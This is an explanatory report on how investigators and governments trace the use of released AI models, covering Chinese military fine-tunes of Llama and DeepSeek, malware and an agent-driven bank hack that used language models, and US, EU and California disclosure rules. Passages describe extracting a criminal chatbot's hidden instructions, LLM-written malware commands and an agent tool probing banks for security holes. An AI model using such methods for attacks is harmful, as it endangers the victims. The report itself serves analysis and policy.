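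*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) repeats two examples that the ChatBIT researchers chose for their own paper. In one, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna got wrong. In the other, ChatBIT gave a fuller explanation of a term used in evaluating weapons.

Pomfret and Pang's Reuters article, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, brought the ChatBIT paper to wide attention in November 2024. They wrote that ChatBIT had outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as ChatGPT-4. The 90% figure originally described Vicuna, and it came from having GPT-4 grade answers to 80 general questions, so it does not measure ChatBIT's usefulness to an army.

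Meta told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at the company, doubted that the project had achieved much, calling 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens that most models train on. Her comparison was between fine-tuning data and the data for a model's original training, which always uses far more text. Vicuna's developers managed to fine-tune their model with about 70,000 conversations.

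The base model was almost certainly the first LLaMA, although the English accounts are inconsistent. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B but date its release to February 2023, five months before Llama 2 came out. Cheung also mentions Llama 2, but cites the paper that introduced the first LLaMA and gives that model's training size of one trillion tokens, half of Llama 2's. The Chinese abstract gives the name as "LLaMA-13B", the spelling Meta used for the first model but not the second.

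The version matters for tracing because Meta shared the first LLaMA only with approved researchers before the weights leaked. Meta may still have the ChatBIT team's application if the team applied for access, but it has no record if they used the leaked copy. In its public statement, Meta did not address how the team got the weights.

Nobody outside the project seems to have examined ChatBIT's weights, so the evidence for its base model is its developers' own statement, which they had little reason to falsify. Their names and employers are public, but they did not say whether any military unit had put ChatBIT into service. They wrote that they would explore strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions in the future. There is good evidence that PLA researchers experimented with a Meta model, but no evidence that commanders relied on one.

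Cheung found similar papers from the defence industry. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar and a second program to make moment-to-moment adjustments. In a simulation, the combination raised the score for successful jamming by about 25% to 31%. Researchers at the arms maker Norinco studied using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises. Another paper is about smart policing in the city of Yueqing, where a language model could summarise incident reports and sort them by type.

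In one heading, Cheung describes Llama-based models as "deployed" for policing and electronic warfare, but in the text he says that researchers are studying these uses, and the jamming result comes from a simulation. Haver (2025) is more careful about degrees of certainty in *Artificial Eyes*, a report from the American security company Recorded Future. Haver judges that the PLA and China's defence industry have "very likely" used open-source and foreign models to develop intelligence tools, and that the PLA has "likely" bought generative AI for intelligence work.

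### Tenders that name DeepSeek and Qwen

The PLA also leaves records on its public procurement website, where units describe what they want to buy. Since early 2025, some units have asked for a particular model by name. Three counts of these records have circulated.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unnamed American official | To June 2025 | Mentions of DeepSeek in the records of the PLA and defence industry | Over 150 |
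| Researchers at the Jamestown Foundation | About six months to October 2025 | Separate PLA documents asking for tools based on DeepSeek | Dozens |
| Reuters and Jamestown | 2025 | PLA tenders naming each model | About 12 for DeepSeek, 1 for Qwen |

The official's figure is the weakest because Reuters could not verify it, according to the version of its story in the Taipei Times (2025), and because one document can mention DeepSeek many times. *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* (Jiang, 2025) reports that China's defence ministry called the story a "slander and smear". The ministry's brief reply gave no details about the records.

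The second count comes from *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), which acknowledges that the number is small for a website that posts around 25,000 notices a day. If "dozens" means 60, about one notice in 75,000 asked for DeepSeek. Most of the other notices have nothing to do with AI, so this ratio does not mean that the PLA rarely uses the model, but it does show that the count covers little of the military's activity.

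DroneXL (2025) gives the third count, a dozen tenders for DeepSeek and one for Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters reported in its October story in the Taipei Times that it had seen some of these tenders but could not verify all those that Jamestown had found. The gap between the two models may also reflect DeepSeek's fame. Cheung and Lau describe how Chinese officials celebrated DeepSeek as a political achievement, which gives a purchasing officer a reason to name it in a request that Qwen could have met.

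Tenders usually reveal more about purpose than research papers do. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related PLA documents from three years. In August 2025, one unit sought a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another asked for a DeepSeek-based system to control a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a hacker training ground that would connect to "DeepSeek and other large models" and support "intelligent attack". A further request concerned propaganda and "psychological attack".

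These documents identify the buyer and the intended use, but a request does not prove that anyone delivered the system or that it worked. McFaul and Bresnick say that the records do not support comprehensive claims about the PLA's adoption of AI. They also wrote their article for the debate over limiting chip sales to China. It appeared in April 2026, as a House committee prepared to discuss such limits, and argues that they would slow the PLA down. An earlier study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024.

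A contract award is stronger evidence than a request. Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools, and singled out Shanxi 100 Trust, a firm licensed for classified work. But the large defence contracts they describe for this firm are for AI hardware. A server that can run DeepSeek can also run many other models, and the purchase record would look the same whichever model it ran.

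A model's name in a tender may not reveal whose model it was built on. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which American export rules barred from China, to do research with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably DeepSeek's retrained version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. If so, the laboratory would be using an American company's model under a Chinese name. Someone outside the laboratory could confirm this in minutes by comparing the model's weights with Llama's if they had the file.

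There is less evidence about police use. Cheung and Lau report that Chinese police are testing DeepSeek to combine case files, write incident reports and analyse surveillance video. They say that most of these projects are pilots and that officers mainly use the model to draft documents. For the claim about drafting, they cite a 2024 book published before DeepSeek became popular with Chinese authorities, so it's unclear how they know this.

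For tracing, these cases differ from ChatBIT mainly in who would want to object. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows military use, so the PLA broke no terms by running it. Foreign governments want to know about such uses but have no claim under the licence.

### Operators who also used a monitored service

Companies that run hosted models investigate suspicious accounts and publish some of what they find. An operator that runs an open-weight model privately can still appear in these reports if it also uses a hosted model, for example to fix its code.

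OpenAI's threat report of February 2025 described a surveillance tool that appeared to run on a version of Meta's Llama. A group of accounts, probably based in China, had used ChatGPT to write sales material and debug code for the tool. According to the group's descriptions, the tool searched social media for posts about protests and other topics sensitive to China and passed reports to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI named the operation Peer Review and banned the accounts.

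OpenAI could read the group's prompts, so the evidence of the tool's purpose is unusually direct, though the claims about who received the reports came from people trying to sell the product. The evidence that the tool used Llama comes from what the accounts revealed about their code. After the ban, the group could no longer ask ChatGPT for help but could keep running the tool. If its programmers had instead asked a second copy of Llama to fix their code, neither OpenAI nor Meta would have seen the activity.

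A Russian influence network called CopyCop apparently made this kind of switch. Recorded Future reported in 2024 that the network used OpenAI's models to rewrite articles for its fake news sites, and in September 2025 that it was running its own uncensored versions of Llama 3. The sites were still public, and researchers could still connect them through shared servers and repeated text. But no AI developer could now read the network's prompts or close its account, as OpenAI could have before.

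Criminal chatbots can reveal their base model in conversation. In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks described two services sold under the name WormGPT, which offered help with phishing and malware. Its researchers got the chatbots to output their hidden instructions. One set of instructions referred to Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the other service relied on the hosted model Grok. This method resembles the black-box tests that developers use to trace their models, but it depended on a seller carelessly writing the model's name into the instructions. The sellers' identities remained unclear.

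### Malware and files left behind

Investigators often find the model's name in the attacker's software. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described a program, now known as LameHug, that attackers had emailed to government offices. The program used a Qwen coding model to write its commands, rather than carrying a fixed list, and then ran them to collect documents from the infected computer. It reached the model through Hugging Face's hosting service, so it had to contain the model's name and an access key. The Ukrainian team attributed the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, based on other features of the attack. Qwen is available to everyone, so its presence did not help identify the attacker.

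A month later, the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it described as the first ransomware powered by AI. The program used the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, running locally through Ollama, to write code that searched and encrypted a victim's files. ESET could read the model's name in the program and see what the program did, but could not tell who had written it or why. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their experiment and that they had uploaded it to a public malware-scanning service during testing. ESET had identified the base model correctly from the start, but news reports had presented an academic prototype as a sign of a new crime wave.

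The largest such investigation so far concerns attacks on South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the attacks exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. The attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese program that directs a language model to look for and exploit security holes. Companies use such programs to test their own defences.

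The American security company CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, describes how the investigation proceeded:

1. CrowdStrike linked the attacks to one internet address.
2. At that address it found a running copy of ARTEX and a folder open to anyone. The folder contained a document with instructions in Chinese for the coding agent Claude Code.
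3. The document mentioned a second address, in Hong Kong, which appeared to be the attacker's main server.
4. Open folders on that server contained ARTEX's settings and records of past Claude Code sessions.

CrowdStrike learned from these files that ARTEX relied mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker had also run Claude Code with Grok 4.6 and with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The session records also showed the attacker's purpose, because the attacker had asked where people sell stolen Korean data.

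The files contained much less information about the operator. In one session, someone asked for help with a CV and gave an age of 26, a university and a home town in Guangdong Province. The user had earlier entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19 (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). The CV might be false or belong to somebody else. When Reuters called a phone number from CrowdStrike's report, the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*).

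CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wants money. As of 8 October, Korean police had not named a suspect. They had identified 28 internet addresses and found that the attacker had used most of them to hide the real source. This outcome is typical. Yonhap's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026) reports that attackers remain unidentified in 16 of the 18 suspected foreign hacks that South Korean financial firms have reported since 2024. The attackers it names are ransomware groups, which have to identify themselves to collect a ransom.

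The House Homeland Security Committee's report on Chinese open-weight models cites the South Korean bank breaches as "an early warning", but the attacker may never have downloaded any weights. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's assessment that the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a company that resells access to models. If so, the reseller may have an account and payment record for the attacker, and whoever ran the model may have logs of the requests. Police could ask for these records, though South Korea may be unable to compel either company to provide them.

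If the attacker had run DeepSeek on a private machine, those records would not exist. CrowdStrike would still have found the model's name in ARTEX's settings, because its evidence came from folders the attacker had left open. If those folders had been password-protected, CrowdStrike would have found nothing. The name also doesn't prove which model was used, because a reseller can advertise one model and supply a cheaper one without the settings showing the difference.

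The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reports that ARTEX's developer responded to the attacks by ending public releases, and that the program's GitHub page disappeared. Copies already downloaded still work.

A search of a suspect's computer can settle all three questions at once. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a man in Wisconsin with using the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce sexual images of children. Instagram had reported his account after he sent images to a minor, and prosecutors say his laptop contained evidence of how he made them. Investigators started with the images and the account, and identified the model last.

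### Authorised military use

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report on ChatBIT, Meta announced that American defence and security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. It made similar exceptions for Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Meta named more than a dozen partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. In September 2025 it extended the offer to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to the institutions of NATO and the European Union.

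According to Meta and its partners, Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster, and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data. Scale AI fine-tuned Llama 3 for military planning and intelligence work and launched it as Defense Llama.

In these cases the operator, the base model and the general purpose are public because the companies advertised them. Advertisements are no better evidence than research papers of how a model is used in service. Scale AI's advertisement showed Defense Llama recommending bombs for an attack on a building, and weapons experts told The Intercept that the advice was worthless. Scale AI replied that the example was only meant to illustrate what such a model could do. Outsiders know that American forces have access to Defense Llama, but, as with ChatBIT, they know little about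 which decisions it has affected.

Other developers' weights have also been adapted for military use. Wired reported in November 2025 that the company EdgeRunner AI had fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss on military documents, and that the US Army and Air Force were about to test the resulting model. Armed forces like open-weight models because they can be run on networks with no internet connection.

Meta's permission for some military uses also makes a match harder to interpret. Suppose an investigator recovers a drone's computer and proves that its language model descends from Llama. Before November 2024, the match alone would have shown a breach of Meta's policy. Since then, the investigator has also had to identify the operator, because a British contractor with Meta's approval and a Chinese one without it could be using the same weights.

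### Chinese military researchers and hosted American models

Hosted models should be easier to trace than released weights, since their developers have user accounts and logs. For comparison, the July 2026 Reuters investigation *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in which researchers, many of them linked to the military, trained their own models on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The Jamestown Foundation had collected most of the papers, and Reuters added about two dozen cases.

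Researchers from PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, wanted help with sensitive military software but considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. According to their paper, they had GPT-3.5 summarise code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that sorts text.

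Every request for a summary had to pass through the systems of OpenAI or a company reselling its models. OpenAI could therefore have had the prompts, a payment record and an internet address. Meta could not have had comparable records for ChatBIT once the weights were on the researchers' own machines. However, OpenAI doesn't offer its service in China, so the unit probably used an intermediary. OpenAI also normally deletes prompts sent through its API after about 30 days, so there may have been little left to search by the time the paper appeared in 2025. OpenAI did not comment. Reporters found the case by reading a publication, as they had with ChatBIT.

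Account records are useful when a developer looks for patterns while the activity is still going on. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had traced more than 24,000 accounts to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which had used them for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer, so Anthropic had to connect the accounts to see the operation. An article in Just Security describes the accounts as fraudulent, so the names on them would not have helped much. Google and Microsoft have also reported similar attempts.

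OpenAI can't monitor the model that Unit 96941 trained. If investigators obtained its weights, a test of which model they were derived from would identify the Chinese base model, not GPT-3.5.

### Which uses remain hidden

The known cases are a biased sample. University researchers describe their work because they need publications, and supply officers who use an open procurement website have to publish what they want. Secret programmes publish neither research nor procurement requests, and competent hackers don't leave the folders on their servers open to the public.

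Suppose an army has 100 projects that use Larch. Forty are research projects with universities, forty are office systems for translation and paperwork, and twenty are secret weapons or intelligence programmes. The table assumes that each kind has a different chance of leaving a public trace.

| Kind of project | Number | Chance of a public trace | Expected to come to light |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| University research | 40 | 50% | 20 |
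| Office systems | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Secret programmes | 20 | 1% | 0.2 |
| Total | 100 | | 28.2 |

Outsiders would learn of about 28 projects. University research would make up 71% of these, although it accounts for only 40% of all projects. Secret programmes would make up less than 1% of the known projects, although they account for 20% of the total. An analyst who had only the public cases could conclude that the army was still experimenting, and would miss the uses that matter most. An analyst could just as easily make the opposite mistake and treat finding only experiments as evidence that something worse was hidden.

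Trends are unreliable for the same reason. Chinese military researchers had little reason to hide their use of Llama before November 2024. After newspapers around the world reported on ChatBIT, naming an American model in a paper became embarrassing, while naming DeepSeek remained a sign of national success. The shift from Llama in 2024 papers to DeepSeek in 2025 tenders probably reflects a real change in use, since DeepSeek's models were better and worked well in Chinese, but some of it may reflect a change in what people are willing to disclose.

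No watermark or fingerprint led to the discovery of any of these cases. In most of them, a paper, a tender, a settings file or the malware itself already named the model, so nobody needed a test to identify it. Where a test could have helped, investigators lacked the necessary material. They did not have ChatBIT's weights, and there is no sign that Meta had put a watermark into Llama 3 that would have been detectable in CopyCop's articles. Tests of whether one model derives from another might become useful when police seize a server with a renamed model on it, or when an army captures a drone.

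Some PLA experts who want DeepSeek used throughout the armed forces worry about leaks and tampering, and Cheung and Lau report that they recommend "watermark tracing" as one safeguard. An army that controls every copy it issues could mark each unit's copy differently.

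## How governments try to find out who uses released models

A government can require companies within its jurisdiction to report which models they run, even though it can't recall copies of a published model. This works only if the companies know which models they run and the government can detect false reports.

### The House investigation

On 29 April 2026, two committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino (Homeland Security) and John Moolenaar (Select Committee on China), wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes Cursor. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), they asked Airbnb about its reliance on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. They asked Anysphere about Composer 2, which it had built on a Moonshot model. At the end of July, they sent DoorDash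 a similar letter.

The chairmen already knew that all three companies used Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had told Bloomberg the previous October that the company preferred "fast and cheap" Qwen in some situations (Lung, *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*). An outside developer had exposed Composer 2's base model. The letter to DoorDash cited an X post in which co-founder Andy Fang described giving simpler AI work to Kimi K2.6, according to Quartz (2026). The chairmen could learn a great deal about these companies this way, but they could not find companies whose use of Chinese models was not already public.

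Over seven months, the committees collected documents, written answers and internal evaluation records, and received briefings from company staff. The letters were requests, but a committee can subpoena a company that refuses. Lying about downstream use is riskier in a congressional investigation than in most other settings, because knowingly giving investigators false information is a federal crime and committee staff can compare an executive's account with the company's own records.

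The answers were unusually specific. Airbnb gave daily totals for its two Qwen systems, and DoorDash counted 25 Chinese model families that had each cost at least $5,000 to run. According to IANS, DoorDash also told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. For Airbnb's systems, the investigation identified the base model, the operator and the purpose, while a test of whether one model descends from another can't identify all three.

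DoorDash's count leaves out cheaper uses. If a suitable chip rents for $2 an hour, a company could run a small model on it continuously for 104 days before spending $5,000.

The House Homeland Security Committee published Garbarino and Moolenaar's report, with a foreword by the two, on 20 November. In the foreword, they write that much of a model's use is hard to track because the model is easy to rename and build into other products. They compare this with the spread of telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

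The comparison with Huawei equipment works better for tracing than for removal. An inspector can find a Huawei radio on a mast, but may need access to a company's servers to find a renamed model. However, a company can replace many models without a site visit, as DoorDash's answers show.

The investigation adds little evidence about how common such use is, because it examined three known users. In their April letter to Anysphere, the chairmen wrote that Chinese models' share of "global AI workloads" had reportedly grown from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later. These figures closely match those in a 2025 study of OpenRouter traffic, in which Chinese open models reached nearly 30% in some weeks. If the chairmen's figures came from that study, they cover only one routing service's customers, much as the 41% download share covers only one repository.

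### Objections to the report

The report comes from two Republican chairmen who want the United States to rely less on Chinese technology. The press release's headline claims that China is trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). Outsiders can't check some of the evidence because it is in a classified annex.

In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), Moolenaar warned that Chinese AI companies could give data they collected from Airbnb and Anysphere to the Chinese government. Chesky disputed this in May, saying that Airbnb was not a customer of Alibaba and gave no data to any Chinese company. He was right that a file of weights can't send data to its developer by itself. By November, according to IANS, the committees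 accepted that user data is much less likely to reach China directly if a company hosts the models on American servers.

Their remaining concern is that a model may have hidden weaknesses or avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors. This is a better reason to ask companies which models they use, because a model keeps these traits wherever it runs, even if no data leaves the country.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, argued that an open-source model's origin should matter less if it has the right licence, since the community would notice if something were wrong. This argument is more convincing for a popular public model than for a version one company has fine-tuned in private. If the community finds a flaw in Qwen, the warning helps only companies that know they are running Qwen.

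In July, more than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The signatories include DoorDash and SpaceX, which now owns Anysphere. They concede that modified versions of released models are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argue that open models help defenders find and fix security holes. The letter doesn't cover disclosure, so a company could sign it and still accept a duty to list the models it uses.

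### AI bills of materials

The chairmen made twelve recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of them, including a standard for where companies get their models and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The chairmen also proposed an AI bill of materials to show buyers which models a product contains.

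Software companies already exchange lists of this kind. CycloneDX, a common format for listing software components, has covered machine-learning models since 2023 and has fields for a component's ancestors. The table shows what a full entry for ClaimDesk 2 might contain.

| Component | What the firm would record | Who knows it first-hand |
|---|---|---|
| ClaimDesk 2 | 4-bit copy of the merged model, with its checksum | The firm |
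| Merged model | 60% claims model, 40% Portuguese model | The firm |
| Claims model | Larch, fine-tuned on 40,000 letters | The firm |
| Portuguese model | Larch, fine-tuned on Portuguese text | Another company |
| Larch | Version, licence and original checksum | Northfield |

The firm has to rely on others for the last two rows. If the Portuguese model's developer names the wrong parent, the firm will unknowingly repeat the mistake. Errors also accumulate along a supply chain. If each of four companies in a chain records its supplier's model correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the whole record will be correct only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

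A bill of materials also goes out of date. Gogia, an analyst quoted on longform.social, argues that companies must update it continuously because AI systems change in use "without triggering traditional procurement events". The firm could swap Larch for another model overnight without changing the insurers' contracts or invoices.

An auditor could check the list by comparing the checksums with those of the files on the firm's servers and by testing the weights to see whether one model descends from another. A buyer without access to those files depends mostly on the contract, which can make the firm liable for a false entry.

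A similar rule already exists for Huawei and ZTE equipment. Under a 2018 law, companies that want federal contracts must state whether they use it. They must first make a "reasonable inquiry", which the rules define as checking information they already have, and they need not do an audit. A contractor that knowingly gives a false answer risks paying triple damages, and an employee who reports the false answer can receive part of the money.

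If the government copied this standard for AI, an insurer that had never asked what was inside ClaimDesk 2 could truthfully say that it knew of no Chinese model. A required bill of materials would prevent this, because the firm selling ClaimDesk 2 would have to tell the insurer what it contained before the sale.

### The plan for public disclosure

Reuters reported on 18 November 2026 that the Trump administration was considering requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the idea. The aim was to discourage companies from using the models through publicity, without restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan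 had much support or would become a formal rule, and no proposed rule is known to have followed by early December.

Moolenaar welcomed the idea. The Chinese embassy objected to what it called politicising technology and trade. Airbnb responded that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it used a limited number of Chinese ones through approved American service providers. That statement and the figure of 80,000 Qwen-assisted exchanges a day could both be true if Airbnb's other systems are much larger. Readers could not learn how much Chinese AI Airbnb uses from a notice saying only that it "uses Chinese AI".

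Officials would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. Thomson Reuters told Reuters, which it owns, that it had "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses. Cursor's Composer 2 also has a Chinese base model, but about three quarters of the computing power behind it went into Cursor's own training. Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B was built from both an Alibaba model and a Google one. The model that a Chinese army laboratory called "DeepSeek-70B" was probably a retrained Llama. If officials went by the base model, they would count the first three as Chinese and the fourth as American, but if they went by the last company to train the model, they would count only the fourth as Chinese.

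The word "use" also needs a definition. DoorDash has tested models that it never put into service, and an insurer that buys ClaimDesk 2 may not know which model the product uses. If the duty covers only companies that run models themselves, the insurer's customers will learn nothing. If it also covers buyers, they will all need something like a bill of materials from their suppliers.

The United States has tried a similar disclosure rule before. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered listed companies to investigate whether certain metals in their products came from mines that financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and to publish the results on their websites. Many companies reported that they could not determine where their metals came from, because supply chains were long and smelters mixed ore from different mines. A federal appeals court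 also ruled that making companies describe their products as not "conflict free" violated their freedom of speech. Requiring companies to state that a product uses Qwen would probably be easier to defend in court because the statement is more factual, but a court might consider the government's wish to shame companies.

In April 2024 China's internet regulator told operators of public generative AI services to display the name and registration number of the registered model they use. An official can check the number against the government's list, but the number doesn't prove which weights are running on the operator's server. Under a technical standard, companies are also supposed to build public services only on registered base models. A company that has secretly built on Llama therefore has a reason to display the name of a Chinese model instead.

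An American notice would be just as hard to verify from outside. Regulators could question a company after a leak like the one that exposed Composer 2, and a false statement to customers might count as a deceptive business practice. If regulators tested every product through its chat window, they would wrongly accuse too many companies. Disclosure would come mostly from companies that have careful lawyers or don't mind the publicity. Slashdot names Coinbase's Brian Armstrong among the technology executives who already publicly promote Chinese models as a way to cut costs.

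The federal government might have trouble identifying which released models its own agencies use. AsiaOne reports that a federal website used an Alibaba model to let visitors search proposed regulations. Civilian agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses but organise these by purpose, so someone looking for every use of Alibaba's Qwen models may still have to ask each agency.

Congress is also considering the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would put the Commerce Department in charge of measuring adoption. The bill passed a House subcommittee on 1 September. According to its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), the department would publish comparisons of American open models with those of foreign adversaries on adoption, cost and performance. In his summary, he doesn't mention requiring companies to report what they run. Without that requirement, the department might have to rely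 on the same download counts and surveys as everyone else, or ask companies to volunteer their records.

### Who has to report under the EU's AI Act

The European Union puts most of its duties on model developers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under these duties, information passes from Northfield to the firm behind ClaimDesk 2, but the firm doesn't have to tell Northfield that it has built on Larch.

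Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to provide the first two items, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The law presumes that it is if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidance, licences that limit commercial use or set a maximum number of users don't qualify for the exemption, so Meta probably wouldn't get it for Llama, whose licence has a 700-million-user condition. The copyright policy and training summary are compulsory even for exempt developers.

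Under the guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The result counts as a new model, and the company has to document its changes. If the company can't find out how much computing power the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

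Fine-tuning rarely comes close to the threshold. Suppose Northfield trained Larch on 15 trillion tokens, and our engineer's forty thousand letters contain 20 million. Fine-tuning takes about as many operations per token as the original training, so she used about 1/750,000 of the computing power used to train Larch. She would need 250,000 times as many letters to reach the threshold. The table compares her model with three real ones. The figures for CodeLlama and Llemma are based on token counts, and the figure for Composer 2 is Cursor's own estimate.

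| Model | Made from | Extra training, as a share of the original | Over a third? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Claims model | Larch | 0.0001% | No |
| CodeLlama | Llama 2 | 25% | No |
| Llemma | CodeLlama | 8% | No |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | 300% | Yes |

CodeLlama and Llemma predate the rule, but they show how a model can change a great deal without crossing the threshold. Their two rounds of training add up to 35% of Llama 2's training, slightly more than a third. If two companies had each carried out one round, neither would have become a provider.

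For companies above the threshold, the training summary is the most useful document for tracing. The Commission's template for the summary includes a field for any general-purpose models the new model was made from. A company that offered a model like Composer 2 in Europe would therefore have to publicly name its Kimi base, even if it released the new model as open source.

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can demand documents and access to the model, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With access to the weights, its experts could compare the model with the parent model the company named. They would still need a reason to investigate that company, and thousands of smaller modifications would never come to their attention.

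The Act covers operators and purposes separately, through its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or set health insurance prices. Providers must register these systems and their intended purposes in an EU database, and public authorities that use them must register too. The technical files must describe any pre-trained model the provider used, but these files go to regulators and aren't public.

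These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission has proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. They would miss many of the uses that governments worry about most. Police and border agencies register in a section closed to the public, and the Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. A program that writes claims letters probably isn't high-risk, so ClaimDesk 2 would not appear in the database.

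### Marking duties in Europe and California

Another part of the AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The Commission has been developing a voluntary code on how to do this. Its first draft, from December 2025, asked developers of open-weight models to build marks into the weights during training, which would help companies that build on those models comply. Even if a mark survived fine-tuning, it would identify the base model but not the user.

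California's AI Transparency Act goes further by making developers enforce disclosure rules on their licensees. It applies to systems that produce images, video or audio and have more than a million monthly users. The developer must embed a hidden disclosure in the output that gives the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. It must also require licensees, by contract, to keep the system able to add this disclosure. If the developer learns that a licensee has disabled this capability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

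A 2025 amendment delayed the law's start from January to August 2026. Developers that break the rules can owe $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. State and local lawyers can ask a court to stop a licensee that keeps using a system after losing its licence.

The developer of a hosted image generator can detect a missing mark and close the customer's account. A developer that has released weights may not know whether it has a million users, and it has no duty to search for licensees who have removed the mark. The 96-hour period begins only when the developer learns of a removal, which gives a cautious developer some reason not to look.

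The rule also fits badly with permissive licences. The copyright licence in Apache 2.0 is irrevocable by its terms and does not require users to keep a mark working. A developer subject to the California law would have to choose different terms before releasing the weights. Even then, revoking a licence would only give the state and the developer grounds to act against a user they had already found, and the user's copy would continue to run.

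From January 2027, the amended law also applies to websites that let Californians download model weights. These sites may not knowingly offer a generative system that doesn't include the required disclosures. This gives a site like Hugging Face a reason to remove models after a complaint, and the rule is easier to enforce because the site has a known operator. But a site that hasn't checked is again protected, because the ban covers only knowing violations, and the rule doesn't affect a user who removes the mark at home and never uploads the result.

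### Export controls

A company applying for a licence to export a controlled product normally has to name the recipient and describe the intended use, information that a public release of model weights does not provide. Officials can refuse the application or inspect the recipient later, and anyone who lies can face criminal charges.

American export rules generally don't cover published technology and software. A developer that posts its weights on an open website therefore doesn't need to identify foreign recipients, and it doesn't know who they are. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule before companies had to comply.

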